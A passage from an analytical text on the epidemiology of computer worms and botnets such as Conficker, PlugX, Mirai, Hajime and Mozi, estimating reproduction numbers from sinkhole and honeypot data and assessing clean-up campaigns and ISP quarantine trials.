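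Some infections may have ended because people threw old computers away. Conficker could not infect Windows 7, so its potential hosts dwindled as people replaced Windows XP and Vista. In many countries the worm declined more slowly than those two systems' market share. Asghari and colleagues infer that owners of infected computers were less likely than others to upgrade, but new infections among the remaining old computers could also explain the slower decline. The researchers also suggest that some long-lived infections might be on forgotten embedded systems (computers built into other equipment), where nobody would notice the infection or patch the system.

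### National clean-up campaigns

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, ran national campaigns against botnets during these years. A campaign centre typically collected data on infected machines, asked internet providers to warn their customers, and offered help with cleaning. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections declined faster in these countries than elsewhere (p = 0.54). If the true rates of decline were the same, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about half the time.

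The campaigns had targeted the right networks, since most infected computers in nearly all these countries belonged to customers of consumer internet providers. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the Conficker data on to those providers. The providers may not have acted on it, because a botnet without an operator looked harmless.

But the test was weak. It compared a handful of countries with several dozen others, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement. Staff at the German centre said that much of the country's response to Conficker took place before the centre opened in 2010. There may also have been an effect in the Netherlands, where consumer providers' share of infected computers fell from 72 percent in 2010 to 37 percent in 2013. Home customers' computers there were evidently cleaned up faster than those on other networks.

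Countries differed more in how many computers the worm infected than in how quickly it declined. At the peak, the hourly average number of infected computers that sinkholes detected ranged across countries from 0.01 percent to more than 1 percent of broadband subscribers. After allowing for the number of vulnerable Windows computers, Asghari and colleagues could explain 78 percent of this variation with two factors, a country's level of digital development and its rate of software piracy. Countries with high piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as those of otherwise similar countries with low piracy. This is only a correlation, but a plausible mechanism is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off the automatic updates that would have protected their computers and removed the worm.

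### PlugX: an abandoned worm on USB sticks

PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely, and hackers linked to China have used it since at least 2008. Around 2020, a group that security researchers call Mustang Panda began using a variant that spreads by USB stick. This variant copies itself to any stick plugged into an infected computer and infects another computer when someone opens the stick's disguised contents. Infection therefore alternates between computers and sticks, as in the model of Wang and colleagues. The variant also copies certain files to the stick, so it can carry data out of air-gapped networks.

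USB sticks can carry malware between continents when their owners travel. Szappanos's *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road* describes a new variant that first drew attention in Papua New Guinea in August 2022. The following January it appeared there again and in Ghana, 10,000 miles away. It also infected computers in Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. Check Point Research traced one such journey for other malware from the same group. An employee of a European hospital shared a presentation by USB stick at a conference in Asia, where a colleague's computer infected the stick. The employee then plugged it in at his hospital, and the infection spread through the hospital's systems.

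The PlugX worm contacted a fixed IP address for instructions, but its operators eventually gave up that address. In September 2023, Aimé and Meslay, two researchers at the French security company Sekoia, acquired it for $7 and turned it into a sinkhole, which received the connections from infected computers (*Unplugging PlugX*, 2024). Over six months, they saw connections from more than 2.5 million different IP addresses in over 170 countries, but from only 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day. About 15 countries accounted for more than 80 percent of the infections, led by Nigeria, India, China and Iran, according to TechRadar's *Millions of devices still connect to this dangerous malware*.

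Mustang Panda had little reason to plant more copies that would report to an address it no longer controlled, so seeding probably did not affect these counts. Even if the daily number had fallen from 100,000 to 90,000 over the six months, the decline would have been about 0.4 percent a week, less than half of Conficker's median. Either infected computers stay infected for years, or new infections replace most of those that disappear.

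### What the sinkholes miscounted

Changing addresses probably inflated Sekoia's six-month total, as they had Torpig's. After the first day, an average of about 13,000 new addresses appeared each day. If each had been a newly infected computer, and the number of infected computers had stayed at about 95,000, the average infection would have lasted only a week.

IP addresses change more often in some countries than in others. At the time of the Conficker study, a German home connection typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months. In six weeks at the end of 2014, the Conficker sinkhole recorded 12 million addresses, but Asghari and colleagues estimated that just under a million computers were infected. Their hourly counts largely avoid this overcounting. These counts miss computers that are switched off, but they still give the correct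 rate of decline as long as the share switched off stays the same.

Shared addresses cause the opposite error. Asghari and colleagues left out India because internet providers there put many customers behind one address, and they could not correct for this. They left out Malaysia because its counts swung for months at a time, probably because something in the country was blocking traffic to the sinkhole. China's count fell sharply near the end of 2010, perhaps because many computers had moved to IPv6, a newer type of address that the sinkhole could not detect.

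Unlike Torpig, PlugX sends no identifier for each infected computer, so researchers can't correct for either error. Sekoia's sinkhole also covered only one of the worm's four known control servers, so computers reporting to the other three are missing from the count.

### Cleaning computers from a distance

PlugX has a built-in command to delete itself, which whoever controls its server can send. One reply from Sekoia's sinkhole was enough to clean a computer, but it left any USB stick infected. Aimé and Meslay also wrote a small program that cleaned both the computer and any stick plugged in at the time. This method was more intrusive because it moved and deleted files on the stick.

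French authorities began a clean-up on 18 July 2024 and offered it to other countries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on infections in their networks and 22 showed interest in deleting the worm. Ten went ahead, mostly with the simpler method. The sinkhole sent 59,475 clean-up messages to 5,539 IP addresses, an average of nearly 11 each. An address could have received several messages because several computers shared it, or because a computer was reinfected or did not respond the first time. The Hacker News (2024) reports that Sekoia was not surprised by the small number of addresses, because the most infected countries had not taken part and some participants had listed only particular networks.

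In the United States, the FBI worked under nine court warrants, the first issued on 28 August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025. The Justice Department announced in January 2025 that the FBI had sent the self-delete command and removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks. Even if none of these overlap with the 5,539 addresses in the other operation, the total is under 10,000, about a tenth of the number of addresses Sekoia had seen in a single day.

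The Justice Department's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, which the FBI filed in December 2024 for the last warrant, states that the operation had run for more than three months "with a consistent rate of disinfection" and that the FBI still expected to find numerous infected computers. Over the whole period, the FBI cleaned an average of about 33 computers a day. If the infected computers had been a fixed group that went online regularly, the FBI would have reached most of them in the first few weeks, and the daily number would then have dropped. The steady rate suggests that more infected computers kept appearing. Some may have just caught the worm from a USB stick, and others may have come back online after months switched off, but the affidavit does not distinguish between them.

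### Sticks as a reservoir

Epidemiologists call a population a reservoir if an infection persists there and can return from it to other hosts. USB sticks could play this role for PlugX. A stick in a drawer or an air-gapped computer can carry the worm for years, out of reach of any command sent over the internet. The self-delete command also doesn't protect the computers it cleans, so the next infected stick can infect them again.

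A small calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that an infected computer stays infected for two weeks on average, and that every two infected computers infect one stick (K21 = 0.5). An infected stick stays infected for 100 weeks and infects one computer in that time (K12 = 1). R is the square root of 0.5, or 0.71, so the worm is dying out. But it dies out very slowly. Computers lose the infection so quickly that their number simply follows the number of infected sticks, and

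weekly decline ≈ removal rate of sticks × (1 − K12 × K21)

which is 1 percent times 0.5, or half a percent a week. The table shows how long the outbreak takes to halve, and what defenders gain by shortening infections in each class.

| Change | K12 × K21 | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 140 weeks |
| Halve the time on computers | 0.25 | 93 weeks |
| Cut the time on computers to almost nothing | 0 | 69 weeks |
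| Halve the time on sticks | 0.25 | 47 weeks |

Halving how long infections last on either computers or USB sticks lowers R by the same amount, but the two changes don't shorten the outbreak equally. However fast defenders clean the computers, the outbreak takes at least 69 weeks to halve, because the sticks take that long on their own. Halving how long infections last on sticks brings the outbreak's halving time below 69 weeks without any extra cleaning of computers.

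A single mass clean-up has even less effect. In this example, 100,000 infected sticks infect 1,000 computers a week, which keeps about 2,000 computers infected at any time. If defenders delete the worm from every computer on the same day, the sticks bring the number back to about 1,300 within two weeks and 1,900 within six. Defenders who checked a sinkhole count a day after the clean-up would see what looked like complete success.

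Real sticks vary more in how much they are used. One in daily use will probably soon be plugged into a computer whose antivirus software cleans it, as the models prompted by Stuxnet assume, while one in a drawer neither infects anything nor gets cleaned. The sticks still infected after several years are therefore mostly the little-used ones, and the number of infected sticks falls more slowly over time. Nobody knows how long real sticks stay infected, because a sinkhole detects only computers.

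Retadup, another Windows worm that spreads on USB drives, shows that an infection can outlast a much larger clean-up. In 2019 the antivirus company Avast and French and US law enforcement removed 850,000 infections, mostly in Latin America, by making the worm delete itself. About five years later someone began re-registering its old control domains and using them to send out other malware, which would have been pointless unless some infected computers were still connecting to them. The Hacker News' *Retadup Worm Resurfaces 7 Years After Takedown to Spread CoffeeLoader Malware* (2026) reports that Kaspersky has since protected about 15,000 computers from the revived worm, most of them in Peru, Angola, Russia and Bolivia. Retadup may have survived on infected USB sticks or on computers that were offline during the 2019 operation.

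## Mirai: one worm across cameras, recorders and routers

Mirai spread among security cameras, digital video recorders and home routers, which few owners think of as computers. It appeared on 1 August 2016 and moved entirely over the internet, without any action by the owners. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* traces it to three men whose company sold protection against floods of internet traffic while secretly causing them. On 30 September, Mirai's author published the source code, and other groups began running their own versions. On 21 October, one of these botnets attacked Dyn, which looks up internet addresses for websites, and cut many people off from Twitter, Netflix and Amazon.

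### Transmission through the operator's machines

An infected device probed random internet addresses for other devices that accepted remote logins. When one answered, the infected device tried ten username and password pairs, chosen at random from a list of 62. Many were factory settings that owners had never changed. If a pair worked, the infected device reported the address and password to a central server. A separate program run by the operator, the loader, then logged in, identified the type of processor and installed the matching version of Mirai. A reboot removed the infection but didn't change the password, so the device could be infected again.

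Mirai crossed easily between classes of device because its loader stored all the versions of the worm. An infected camera did not need to carry the version that ran on routers. Infected cameras and routers therefore passed Mirai to the same mix of devices.

It also made every transmission depend on the operator's machines. If the report server or the loader had stopped, every entry of K would have dropped to zero, even with hundreds of thousands of devices still scanning. Conficker kept growing for more than a year after its operators had largely abandoned it, which the original Mirai could not have done.

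The loader also makes transmission hard to distinguish from seeding. An infection counts as transmission if an infected device found the victim, and as seeding if the operator's own scan did. The loader delivers the malware in both cases, so the source address can't be used to tell them apart. A honeypot can distinguish the two only if it also records whether an infected device had guessed its password beforehand.

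### Growth, plateau and decline

Most of what we know about Mirai's growth comes from *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), by Antonakakis, April and colleagues. They used a network telescope of 4.7 million addresses, about one in every 900 on the internet, and recognised Mirai's probes by an unusual pattern in their numbering. Over seven months the telescope received such probes from 55.4 million addresses. Because devices change addresses, the researchers instead counted the hosts scanning at the start of each hour, which peaked at about 600,000.

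On 1 August, one machine at a hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. Forty minutes after it stopped, 834 devices began scanning within one minute. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. The researchers put the early doubling time at 76 minutes, slower than Code-Red's 37 minutes. They suggest this was because the devices were slow, guessing passwords often failed, or the loader could not keep up.

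In September the number of infected devices levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000. It peaked at 600,000 at the end of November, after a new version began to attack routers through a software flaw. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000. A few networks accounted for much of the decline. Telefónica Colombia lost 98.5 percent of its infected devices between 21 September and the end of February, and the Vietnamese provider VNPT lost 90 percent. Antonakakis and colleagues take this as a sign that some providers acted against the worm.

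### Estimating R from the doubling time

In the one-class model, the growth rate is the infection rate minus the removal rate, and R is the infection rate divided by the removal rate. The removal rate is 1 divided by the mean infected lifetime, so

R = 1 + growth rate × mean infected lifetime

A population that doubles every 76 minutes grows at a rate of 0.547 per hour (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 1.27 hours). R is about 6.5 if infections last ten hours on average, and about 14 if they last 24 hours.

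Nobody seems to have measured how long infections lasted in August 2016. Griffioen (2022), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence*, found that routers infected with Mirai or its descendants in early 2018 stayed infected for 12 hours on average, which would give an R of 7.6. By then, with few vulnerable devices left to find, he measured an actual R of only 1.0033.

These early estimates are too high if the operator was also seeding, because the formula counts every new infection as transmission from an infected device. A population of 11,000 that grows at 0.547 per hour gains about 100 devices in the next minute. If the operator's own scans supplied 50 of them, the growth due to transmission is half as fast, and R for a ten-hour lifetime falls from 6.5 to 3.7.

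The operator almost certainly seeded the botnet at the start. At the infection rate that the 76-minute doubling time implies, 834 devices would have infected only about 80 others in nine minutes, but the number of infected devices grew by 10,000. Most likely, the loader was working through a list of victims from the two-hour scan.

The 76-minute doubling time can't have lasted long either. At that rate, the population would have gone from 11,000 to 64,500 in a little over three hours, but it took almost 20. The average doubling time over that period was nearly eight hours, which gives much lower values of R:

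| Mean infected lifetime | R from the 76-minute doubling time | R from average growth between 10 minutes and 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 12 hours | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| 24 hours | 14 | 3.1 |

The lower figures may understate R at the very start, because Mirai had already infected some of the easiest targets by the end of the first day. If the loader was working at its limit, that would also have slowed growth, and the figures would partly reflect the capacity of the operator's server.

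Scanning speed gives a rough check. In the model of *IoT Security* (2018), an infected device finds new victims at a rate equal to its scanning speed times the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable devices. Antonakakis and colleagues estimate that most infected devices sent less than 250 bytes of probes per second, or about six probes. If 300,000 of the 3.95 billion addresses that Mirai scanned belonged to vulnerable devices, a device at that speed would reach 1.7 of them an hour. With ten guesses from a list of 62 logins, it would get into about one in six of those, or 0.28 an hour. For infections to double every 76 minutes and last ten hours each, a device would need to infect about 0.65 others an hour. The gap could be due to seeding or to a minority of faster devices, and the researchers say their speeds are underestimates.

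Uneven infection lifetimes, by contrast, raise the estimate of R. The formula assumes a constant removal rate, under which the standard deviation of infected lifetimes equals their mean. Griffioen's routers had a mean of 12 hours and a standard deviation of 89, so a few infections must have lasted far longer than the rest. Suppose that nine in ten infections last one hour and the tenth lasts 111 hours, which also averages 12. To produce the same growth despite losing so many devices so early, the remaining ones must infect others faster, and R comes to about 14 instead of 7.6. The early estimates are therefore upper bounds only if the assumption about lifetimes is right. R was probably well above 1 on the first day, but the data do not support a more precise estimate.

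### Which devices caught it

To identify infected devices, Antonakakis and colleagues used internet-wide scans by Censys, which record the text, or banner, that a device returns when something connects to it. They had 1.8 million banners from 1.2 million infected addresses and could identify the device from 31.5 percent of them. The result depended heavily on which service the scan contacted:

| Service | Routers | Cameras and recorders | Unidentified |
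|---|---|---|---|
| Secure web pages | 6.3% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| File transfer | 49.5% | 0.4% | 49.0% |
| Remote login (Telnet) | 17.4% | 9.4% | 73.1% |
| Remote login (SSH) | 4.0% | none listed | 95.6% |
| Remote management of routers | 4.7% | none listed | 95.3% |

Scans that identified infected devices by their web pages found nearly six cameras or recorders for each router, while scans that used file transfer services found more than a hundred routers for each camera or recorder. Part of the reason is that Mirai shut down some services on the devices it infected, so a scan could only reach devices that still had others running. Another is that a camera at home usually shares its router's internet address, so some routers counted as infected may have been healthy ones connected to infected cameras. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT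 Botnet* (2019), suspect that such scans overcount routers for this reason.

Cameras, recorders and routers clearly made up most of the identifiable devices, but their proportions are unknown. Filling in K requires each class's share of new infections. Even an accurate census would give only each class's share of the devices infected at one time, which overrepresents classes that stay infected longer.

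### What a new class of device adds

Because the original Mirai scanned indiscriminately, its R0 is the sum of the diagonal entries of K, one for each class of device. If the operator makes a new class vulnerable, the sum gains a term.

The other terms stay the same only if infected devices keep probing the old classes at the same rate as before. Suppose the classes with weak passwords contribute 1.7 to R0 when infected devices spend all their probes on them, and routers with a software flaw would contribute 1.2 if they received all the probes instead.

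| How infected devices scan | R0 |
|---|---|
| All look for both, with twice as many probes | 1.7 + 1.2 = 2.9 |
| All look for both, with half their probes for each | 0.85 + 0.6 = 1.45 |
| Each looks only for devices with the weakness through which it caught the worm | 1.7 |

With a fixed number of probes, adding a class can therefore lower R0. The last row in effect describes two separate outbreaks, and R0 is the larger of their reproduction numbers.

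A longer password list has a similar drawback. One probe can find a device of any class, but Mirai then tries only ten username and password pairs on it. If the list doubles from 62 pairs to 124, the chance that Mirai tries any particular pair falls from 16 percent to 8. This may help explain why Antonakakis and colleagues found no clear link between new features and success. One group that kept adding passwords ranked only 19th of 33 by the number of lookups of its control servers at a large US internet provider. The group that ranked highest had made no visible changes to its malware. Mirai also removed rival malware, so the groups competed for the same devices, and password lists alone did not decide which botnet grew largest.

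### The router exploit of November 2016

On 26 November 2016 a version of Mirai began to attack home routers through a flaw in the interface that internet providers use to manage them, so even routers with strong passwords were vulnerable. Within days the total number of infected devices peaked at 600,000.

New operators cannot explain this rise. *A Few Observations of The New Mirai Variant on Port 7547* (2016), by the Chinese security research group 360 Netlab, found that the new version used the same control and report servers as a Mirai sample from 9 November, so the same people were very likely behind both. Many new groups had also started botnets since the release of the source code, without causing a comparable rise in the total. The location of the infections also points to a new class of device. European providers such as Eircom and TalkTalk suddenly appeared among the ten most infected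 networks but had dropped back by 10 December. 360 Netlab still found the most newly infected devices in Brazil, so the change was not confined to Europe.

But routers infected through the flaw passed the worm almost exclusively to other routers with the same flaw, as in the last row of the table, so the new class did not add a term to the R0 of the existing worm. Of all the Mirai-infected devices that 360 Netlab's honeypot had recorded, 96.4 percent looked for weak passwords, 3.1 percent looked only for the router flaw, and no more than 0.1 percent did both. A honeypot receives few probes from each device and could miss some that did both, but this one recorded 11 percent of devices using both of the original worm's login channels. The peak of 600,000 was the sum of two outbreaks, so it does not show that the older one was spreading any better.

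The data also do not show how many of the routers caught the worm from other routers, because the operators could have scanned for the flaw and planted the worm directly. The evidence does distinguish fairly well between a new class of device and new operators.

The best-known effect of the exploit was an outage at Deutsche Telekom that affected about 900,000 customers. Bursztein, in *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, writes that the attack compromised 900,000 of the company's routers. Deutsche Telekom's *13 answers to attack on routers* says that none were infected and that the routers crashed under the mass of requests, and the company repeated this in *Router attack* (2017), after British police had arrested a suspect. The telescope count supports the company, because even at its peak it showed fewer than 900,000 infected devices worldwide.

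This also casts doubt on one explanation for how the outbreak ended. Antonakakis and colleagues, including Bursztein, thought Deutsche Telekom's patching of its routers best explained the decline after the peak. Those routers never caught the worm, so patching them may have prevented infections but can't have removed any. Infections must have declined on other providers' networks, through patches, filters or reboots.

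### Satori and Hajime

In December 2017 a Mirai variant called Satori changed its targets and how it spread. Infected devices used newly added exploits for two software flaws to make other devices download the malware from a fixed server, so it no longer needed a loader to log in. 360 Netlab's *Warning* (2017) reports that within 12 hours 263,250 addresses scanned for one of the flaws and 19,403 for the other. Benjamin's *Large mirai-variant* (2017), a message from the provider CenturyLink to other network engineers, put the botnet at more than 500,000 devices.

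We cannot tell how much the new targets contributed to Satori's growth, because removing the loader may also have removed a bottleneck. 360 Netlab linked the outbreak to an earlier wave of password guessing, so the operators were probably not new, and some of the 263,250 addresses may have belonged to already infected devices that had received an update. About two hours after 360 Netlab published its report, the control server ordered the devices to stop scanning and scanning dropped worldwide, so the operators could cut R to almost zero with one command even without a loader.

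Hajime, a rival worm that infected many of the same devices as Mirai, provides a cleaner test. It appears to have had a single operator throughout, and infected devices passed the malware on directly. Each infection had its own cryptographic key, so Herwig and colleagues could count infections without relying on internet addresses. On 24 March 2018 the operator released an update that attacked MikroTik routers. Hajime had about 42,700 active infections in the last hour of that day, 71,000 in the next hour and 93,000 a day later.

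MikroTik routers rose from 0.8 percent to 80 percent of the infected devices that Censys scanned. Their true share must have been smaller, since newly infected devices made up only about half of the botnet, but a new class of device clearly caused the growth. Infections also lasted longer afterwards, with the median rising from 5.6 to 6.9 hours. Since neither the operator nor the means of transmission had changed, this is the best evidence that a new class alone can double a botnet within about a day, although the operator could have infected some of the routers directly.

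The simple sum for R0 does not work for Hajime, however, because what a device scanned for depended on its processor. Only devices with one type of processor attacked MikroTik routers, so an infected camera with a different processor could not pass the worm to them. Calculating R0 would require the full matrix, with separate columns for different processors.

An earlier update, in January 2017, gave Hajime the same router exploit that Mirai had used. The number of addresses attacking with that exploit rose from about 2,300 to 4,000 within two hours. This is weaker evidence, because the method counted only devices that used the exploit, and some of them may have been infected earlier and just received the update.

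In May 2018 a further router exploit took Hajime to almost 96,000 infections, but by the end of the month it was back to about 42,000. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (2023) concludes from such spikes that these botnets find vulnerable devices very efficiently, and that later infections are mostly reinfections or newly connected devices. A new class of device can therefore push R well above 1 for a day or two, until the worm has infected most of the devices it can reach.

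## Mirai and Mozi after the first wave: whether botnets of home devices sustain themselves

By early 2018 the number of home devices infected with Mirai or its descendants had roughly levelled off. Infected devices may have been infecting new ones fast enough to replace those lost, or operators may have been making up the losses by infecting devices directly. Griffioen and Doerr concluded in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (2020) that these botnets would die out without continual effort from their operators. A later study that Griffioen worked on found that another botnet, Mozi, was still spreading two years after an update meant to dismantle it.

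### Following each infection from its start

According to Griffioen's thesis, the researchers in the Mirai study spent six weeks running 7,500 honeypots that imitated home devices, on the networks of three home internet providers, a cloud company and a large organisation. The honeypots received 300 million login attempts from 203,920 addresses. Each strain's commands contained its name, so the researchers could tell which of 39 strains had infected each attacker. They also used a network telescope of about 65,000 addresses. To check their coverage, they compared their results with traffic records from a large internet carrier, which contained only 2.9 percent more addresses guessing passwords.

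A device that reboots and soon catches Mirai again normally looks the same from outside as one that stayed infected. A flaw in Mirai's code let researchers tell the two apart. Mirai picks its targets with a random number generator, which restarts with every infection from values such as the time on the device's clock. These values vary so little that the researchers could try them all and find the ones that had produced the probes they received. From this they knew when the infection began. They treated the infection as over when its probes stopped arriving.

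The 12-hour average for routers comes from this method. The malware itself may be part of the reason infections are so short. Griffioen infers that some strains crash some devices. In one network, infections by two strains lasted an average of 106 and 32 minutes before the device rebooted, while Hajime infections lasted nine times as long as the network's average infection.

A large share of the devices never caught Mirai again after losing it. Among those that did, the next infection came after 33 hours on average, or 1.5 hours if it was the same strain. Devices that had been infected before still accounted for 88.5 percent of all new infections.

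### Why a ratio of 1 does not settle the question

On an average day, 27,182 devices caught Mirai or one of its variants and 26,757 lost it. The ratio of these averages is 1.016, slightly above Griffioen's figure of 1.0033 for R.

The ratio of new infections to removals equals R plus the number of seeds (infections that operators plant) per removal, so it equals R only when there are no seeds. In any population that stays level, new infections match removals, and the ratio is close to 1 whether operators plant none of the new infections or all of them. If a tenth of the 27,182 new infections were seeds, R was 0.91, and if half were, it was 0.51.

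A worm with an R of 1 can be well established. If people reboot their devices but never fix them, a worm with an R0 of 3 spreads until only a third of the devices are still susceptible. R is then 1, and the worm can stay at that level indefinitely without an operator.

The argument for seeding therefore depends on other evidence. The number of devices infected with a strain sometimes jumped within hours, especially for the smaller strains, whereas thousands of devices probing random addresses should produce a steadier flow of new infections. The quick return of the same strain also suggests that operators kept lists of vulnerable devices and reinfected any that dropped out. Griffioen thinks this is likely but could not prove it from outside. If every reinfection came from such a list and every first infection came from another device, R was only about 0.12.

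Botnets tended to grow less when they were large, which Griffioen takes as a sign that they were shrinking. This evidence is weaker, because a population that fluctuates around a constant level shows the same pattern, as it tends to fall from its peaks and recover from its troughs.

The honeypots could have helped measure the share of seeds. Mirai's loaders log in with the right password on the first attempt. The researchers matched these logins to infected devices that had guessed the password earlier, to work out which loaders served which strains. Counting the loader logins that had no match would have given at least a rough estimate of seeding.

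The conclusion is safer if it means only that the strains could not have outlived their operators' servers. Almost all of them depended on central loaders, as the original Mirai did, and would have died out without them, even if R was well above 1 while the servers were running.

### Mozi without its operators

Mozi appeared in September 2019 and infects routers, video recorders and similar devices through weak passwords and old software flaws. It needs no central loader, because each new device downloads the malware from one already infected. Infected devices keep lists of one another and pass on the operators' instructions through a network based on the file-sharing system BitTorrent. In late 2023 someone, possibly Mozi's creators or the Chinese authorities, sent out an update that replaced the malware with an inactive program.

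Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie* (2026), measured what remained of Mozi during ten months of 2025. They set up about 2,300 addresses that accepted incoming connections, recorded the attacks on them, and used about 65,000 more addresses as an ordinary network telescope. For about four months they also asked infected devices for their lists of other infected devices. They found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day, compared with about 17,000 in a 2022 study.

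Nearly all of these hosts were trying to infect others. Of the 172,706 listed hosts that had not attacked the 2,300 addresses, all but 6,065 had sent probes to the larger telescope.

There was no sign of an operator. Five versions of the malware and five sets of instructions were circulating, and no new ones appeared in ten months. The newest flaw that Mozi exploited dated from 2022, and the web address that many of the devices reported to seemed to be offline. Somebody could still have been planting old copies, but would have had little to gain.

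Mohammed and colleagues do not estimate R, but their results make a value below 1 unlikely. Each Mozi infection has its own identifier, and infections measured this way lasted 49 hours on average. The number of infected devices stayed roughly level over ten months. Without seeding, an R of 0.9 would have reduced that number by about 5 percent a day, halving it every two weeks. Even an R of 0.99 would have reduced it by about three quarters over the ten months.

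The 49-hour figure may be too low, because 2,300 addresses receive few attacks from each device and can miss the beginning and end of an infection. But even if infections lasted 20 days on average, an R of 0.9 would have cut the botnet by about 97 percent in two years. This is the best evidence so far that malware on home devices can sustain itself. The study has no count from just after the update, so Mozi may have lost few devices, or lost many and recovered. If it recovered without an operator, R was above 1 for part of that time.

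The median Mozi infection lasted 10.4 hours, but the average was nearly five times as long. If all infected devices attack at the same rate, the shorter half of infections can cause at most 11 percent of new ones. Mozi's survival therefore depends mainly on a minority of devices that stay infected for days or months.

Mohammed and colleagues describe 710 "supernodes", which appear in the lists of many other devices. Of these, 83 were active throughout the measurement period. The researchers suggest that removing the supernodes could disrupt the botnet. Removing them might stop infected devices from finding each other and passing on instructions, but it would probably do less to stop the spread, since a victim gets the malware from its attacker.

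### Why Mozi outlived its operators

The clearest difference is in what delivers the malware. During the study, 165,989 addresses offered Mozi for download. Mohammed and colleagues compared it with a botnet that still had an active operator and used seven download servers. Shutting those down could stop that botnet from spreading, but Mozi has no comparable target, so defenders have to clean the devices or make them immune.

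Mozi's infections also seem to last longer than the 12 hours that Griffioen measured for routers with Mirai. At the same infection rate, infections that last four times as long give an R four times as high. But the two studies covered different mixes of devices and timed infections differently, so the true ratio of infection lifetimes is uncertain. Mirai disappears when a device reboots. Mohammed and colleagues did not test whether Mozi does too, so its infections could last longer because it survives reboots better or because people rarely switch off the devices it infects.

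Both kinds of botnet need a supply of vulnerable devices. In 2018 dozens of Mirai strains were competing for largely the same devices, and about 28,000 devices switched strains at least once. Mozi exploits at least eleven old flaws as well as weak passwords, so it can infect more types of device. Its numbers should still have fallen as people patched or replaced old equipment. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that owners are not patching, or that vulnerable devices keep coming online.

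Pakistan provides some support for the second explanation. Infections there increased sharply from early September 2025, and at one internet provider the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014. Most attacks from the affected networks now used a flaw in an old Netgear router. The researchers think old or discontinued devices had been added to the network, but have no direct evidence.

The two studies also use different tests of whether a botnet sustains itself. The Mirai study compared new infections with removals while operators were active, and the Mozi study observed a botnet after its operators had apparently left. The ratio of new infections to removals would be close to 1 for Mozi as well, so the studies' opposite conclusions don't show that Mirai had the lower R. Mirai might also have persisted if its operators had left but its loaders had kept running.

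### Clean-up at an internet provider

Neither study could establish why an infection ended. An internet provider can investigate this because it can identify and contact the customer using an infected address. For *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues worked with a European provider with several million customers. The provider received daily reports of infected addresses from Shadowserver, a non-profit security organisation.

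The researchers randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, who could reach only 41 websites and saw a page explaining how to remove the malware. It emailed the second group the same advice and told the third nothing for two weeks. The researchers also followed customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier with a less clear message, and customers of its business service and cheaper brand, who received no warning.

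| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median duration of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine, clearer message | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Quarantine, earlier message | 97 | 88% | 27 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Cheaper brand, no warning | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business service, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantine worked better than no warning (p = 0.04), while email made no detectable difference. About 40 percent of the quarantined customers told the provider they had disconnected a device, against 7.5 percent of those who were only emailed. Roughly a third of the quarantined customers ran antivirus software on their PC, though this can't remove Mirai from a camera.

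These infections look much longer than the 12 hours in Griffioen's study because Çetin and colleagues called a device clean only if it did not reappear in the following 21 days. A device that rebooted and caught Mirai again an hour later counted as infected throughout. Their figures measure how long a device took to stop catching Mirai, whereas Griffioen's measure the time to the next reboot or crash.

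The removal rate was far from constant. If it had been constant, a median of 66 hours would have left only 3 percent of the unwarned customers infected after 14 days, but 26 percent still were. The type of device may explain some of this variation. After 14 days, about half of the cameras and recorders were still infected, compared with about a fifth of the routers and storage drives. These are among the few removal figures for separate host classes, but the researchers could identify so few devices that the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.1).

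### The missing reinfections

Reboots alone can't explain these results. Çetin and colleagues infected seven devices with Mirai in the laboratory, and a reboot stopped it on all of them. When they reconnected the devices to the internet without changing the passwords, six caught malware again within an hour on average, the fastest in under two minutes. The seventh, a camera, blocked logins for 30 minutes after each wrong password and stayed clean for 48 hours.

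Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier quarantine group had another infection in the next five months. Some had probably disconnected the device, changed its password or reset the router so it no longer exposed the device to the internet. But most of the unwarned customers also stayed clean for at least three weeks, and they had no obvious reason to take these steps. About 37 percent of their infections disappeared from the telescope data within an hour, so some devices may have been exposed only briefly. Çetin and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation.

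The result also seems to conflict with the finding that 88.5 percent of new infections were on devices infected before. The provider's customers may have been unusual, or a minority of devices elsewhere may have been reinfected many times. Some apparent reinfections may also have been infections of different devices, since providers reassign addresses.

### Later studies of customers

*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial with 177 customers on how people respond to a warning. Of those warned, 92 percent took at least one of the five recommended steps, but only 24 percent took all five. Taking all five raised the probability of a successful clean-up by 32 percent. Competing malware in the same home lowered it by 54 percent.

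Most of this evidence concerns malware that a reboot removes. *Difficult for Thee, But Not for Me* (Rodríguez, Fukkink and colleagues, 2022) compared Mirai with QSnatch, which infects network storage drives and survives a reboot. QSnatch infections lasted five times as long on average, and 30 percent of the affected customers were still infected after six months. If both infected other devices at the same rate, QSnatch would have five times Mirai's R. The manufacturer's instructions for removing QSnatch listed 84 actions, but owners generally cleaned their drives soon after their provider warned them.

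Quarantine also works for other malware. Çetin, Altena and colleagues studied 1,208 quarantined customers in 2017, most of whom had malware on their PCs. Customers could easily release themselves without cleaning anything, but 71 percent got rid of the infection during their first quarantine.

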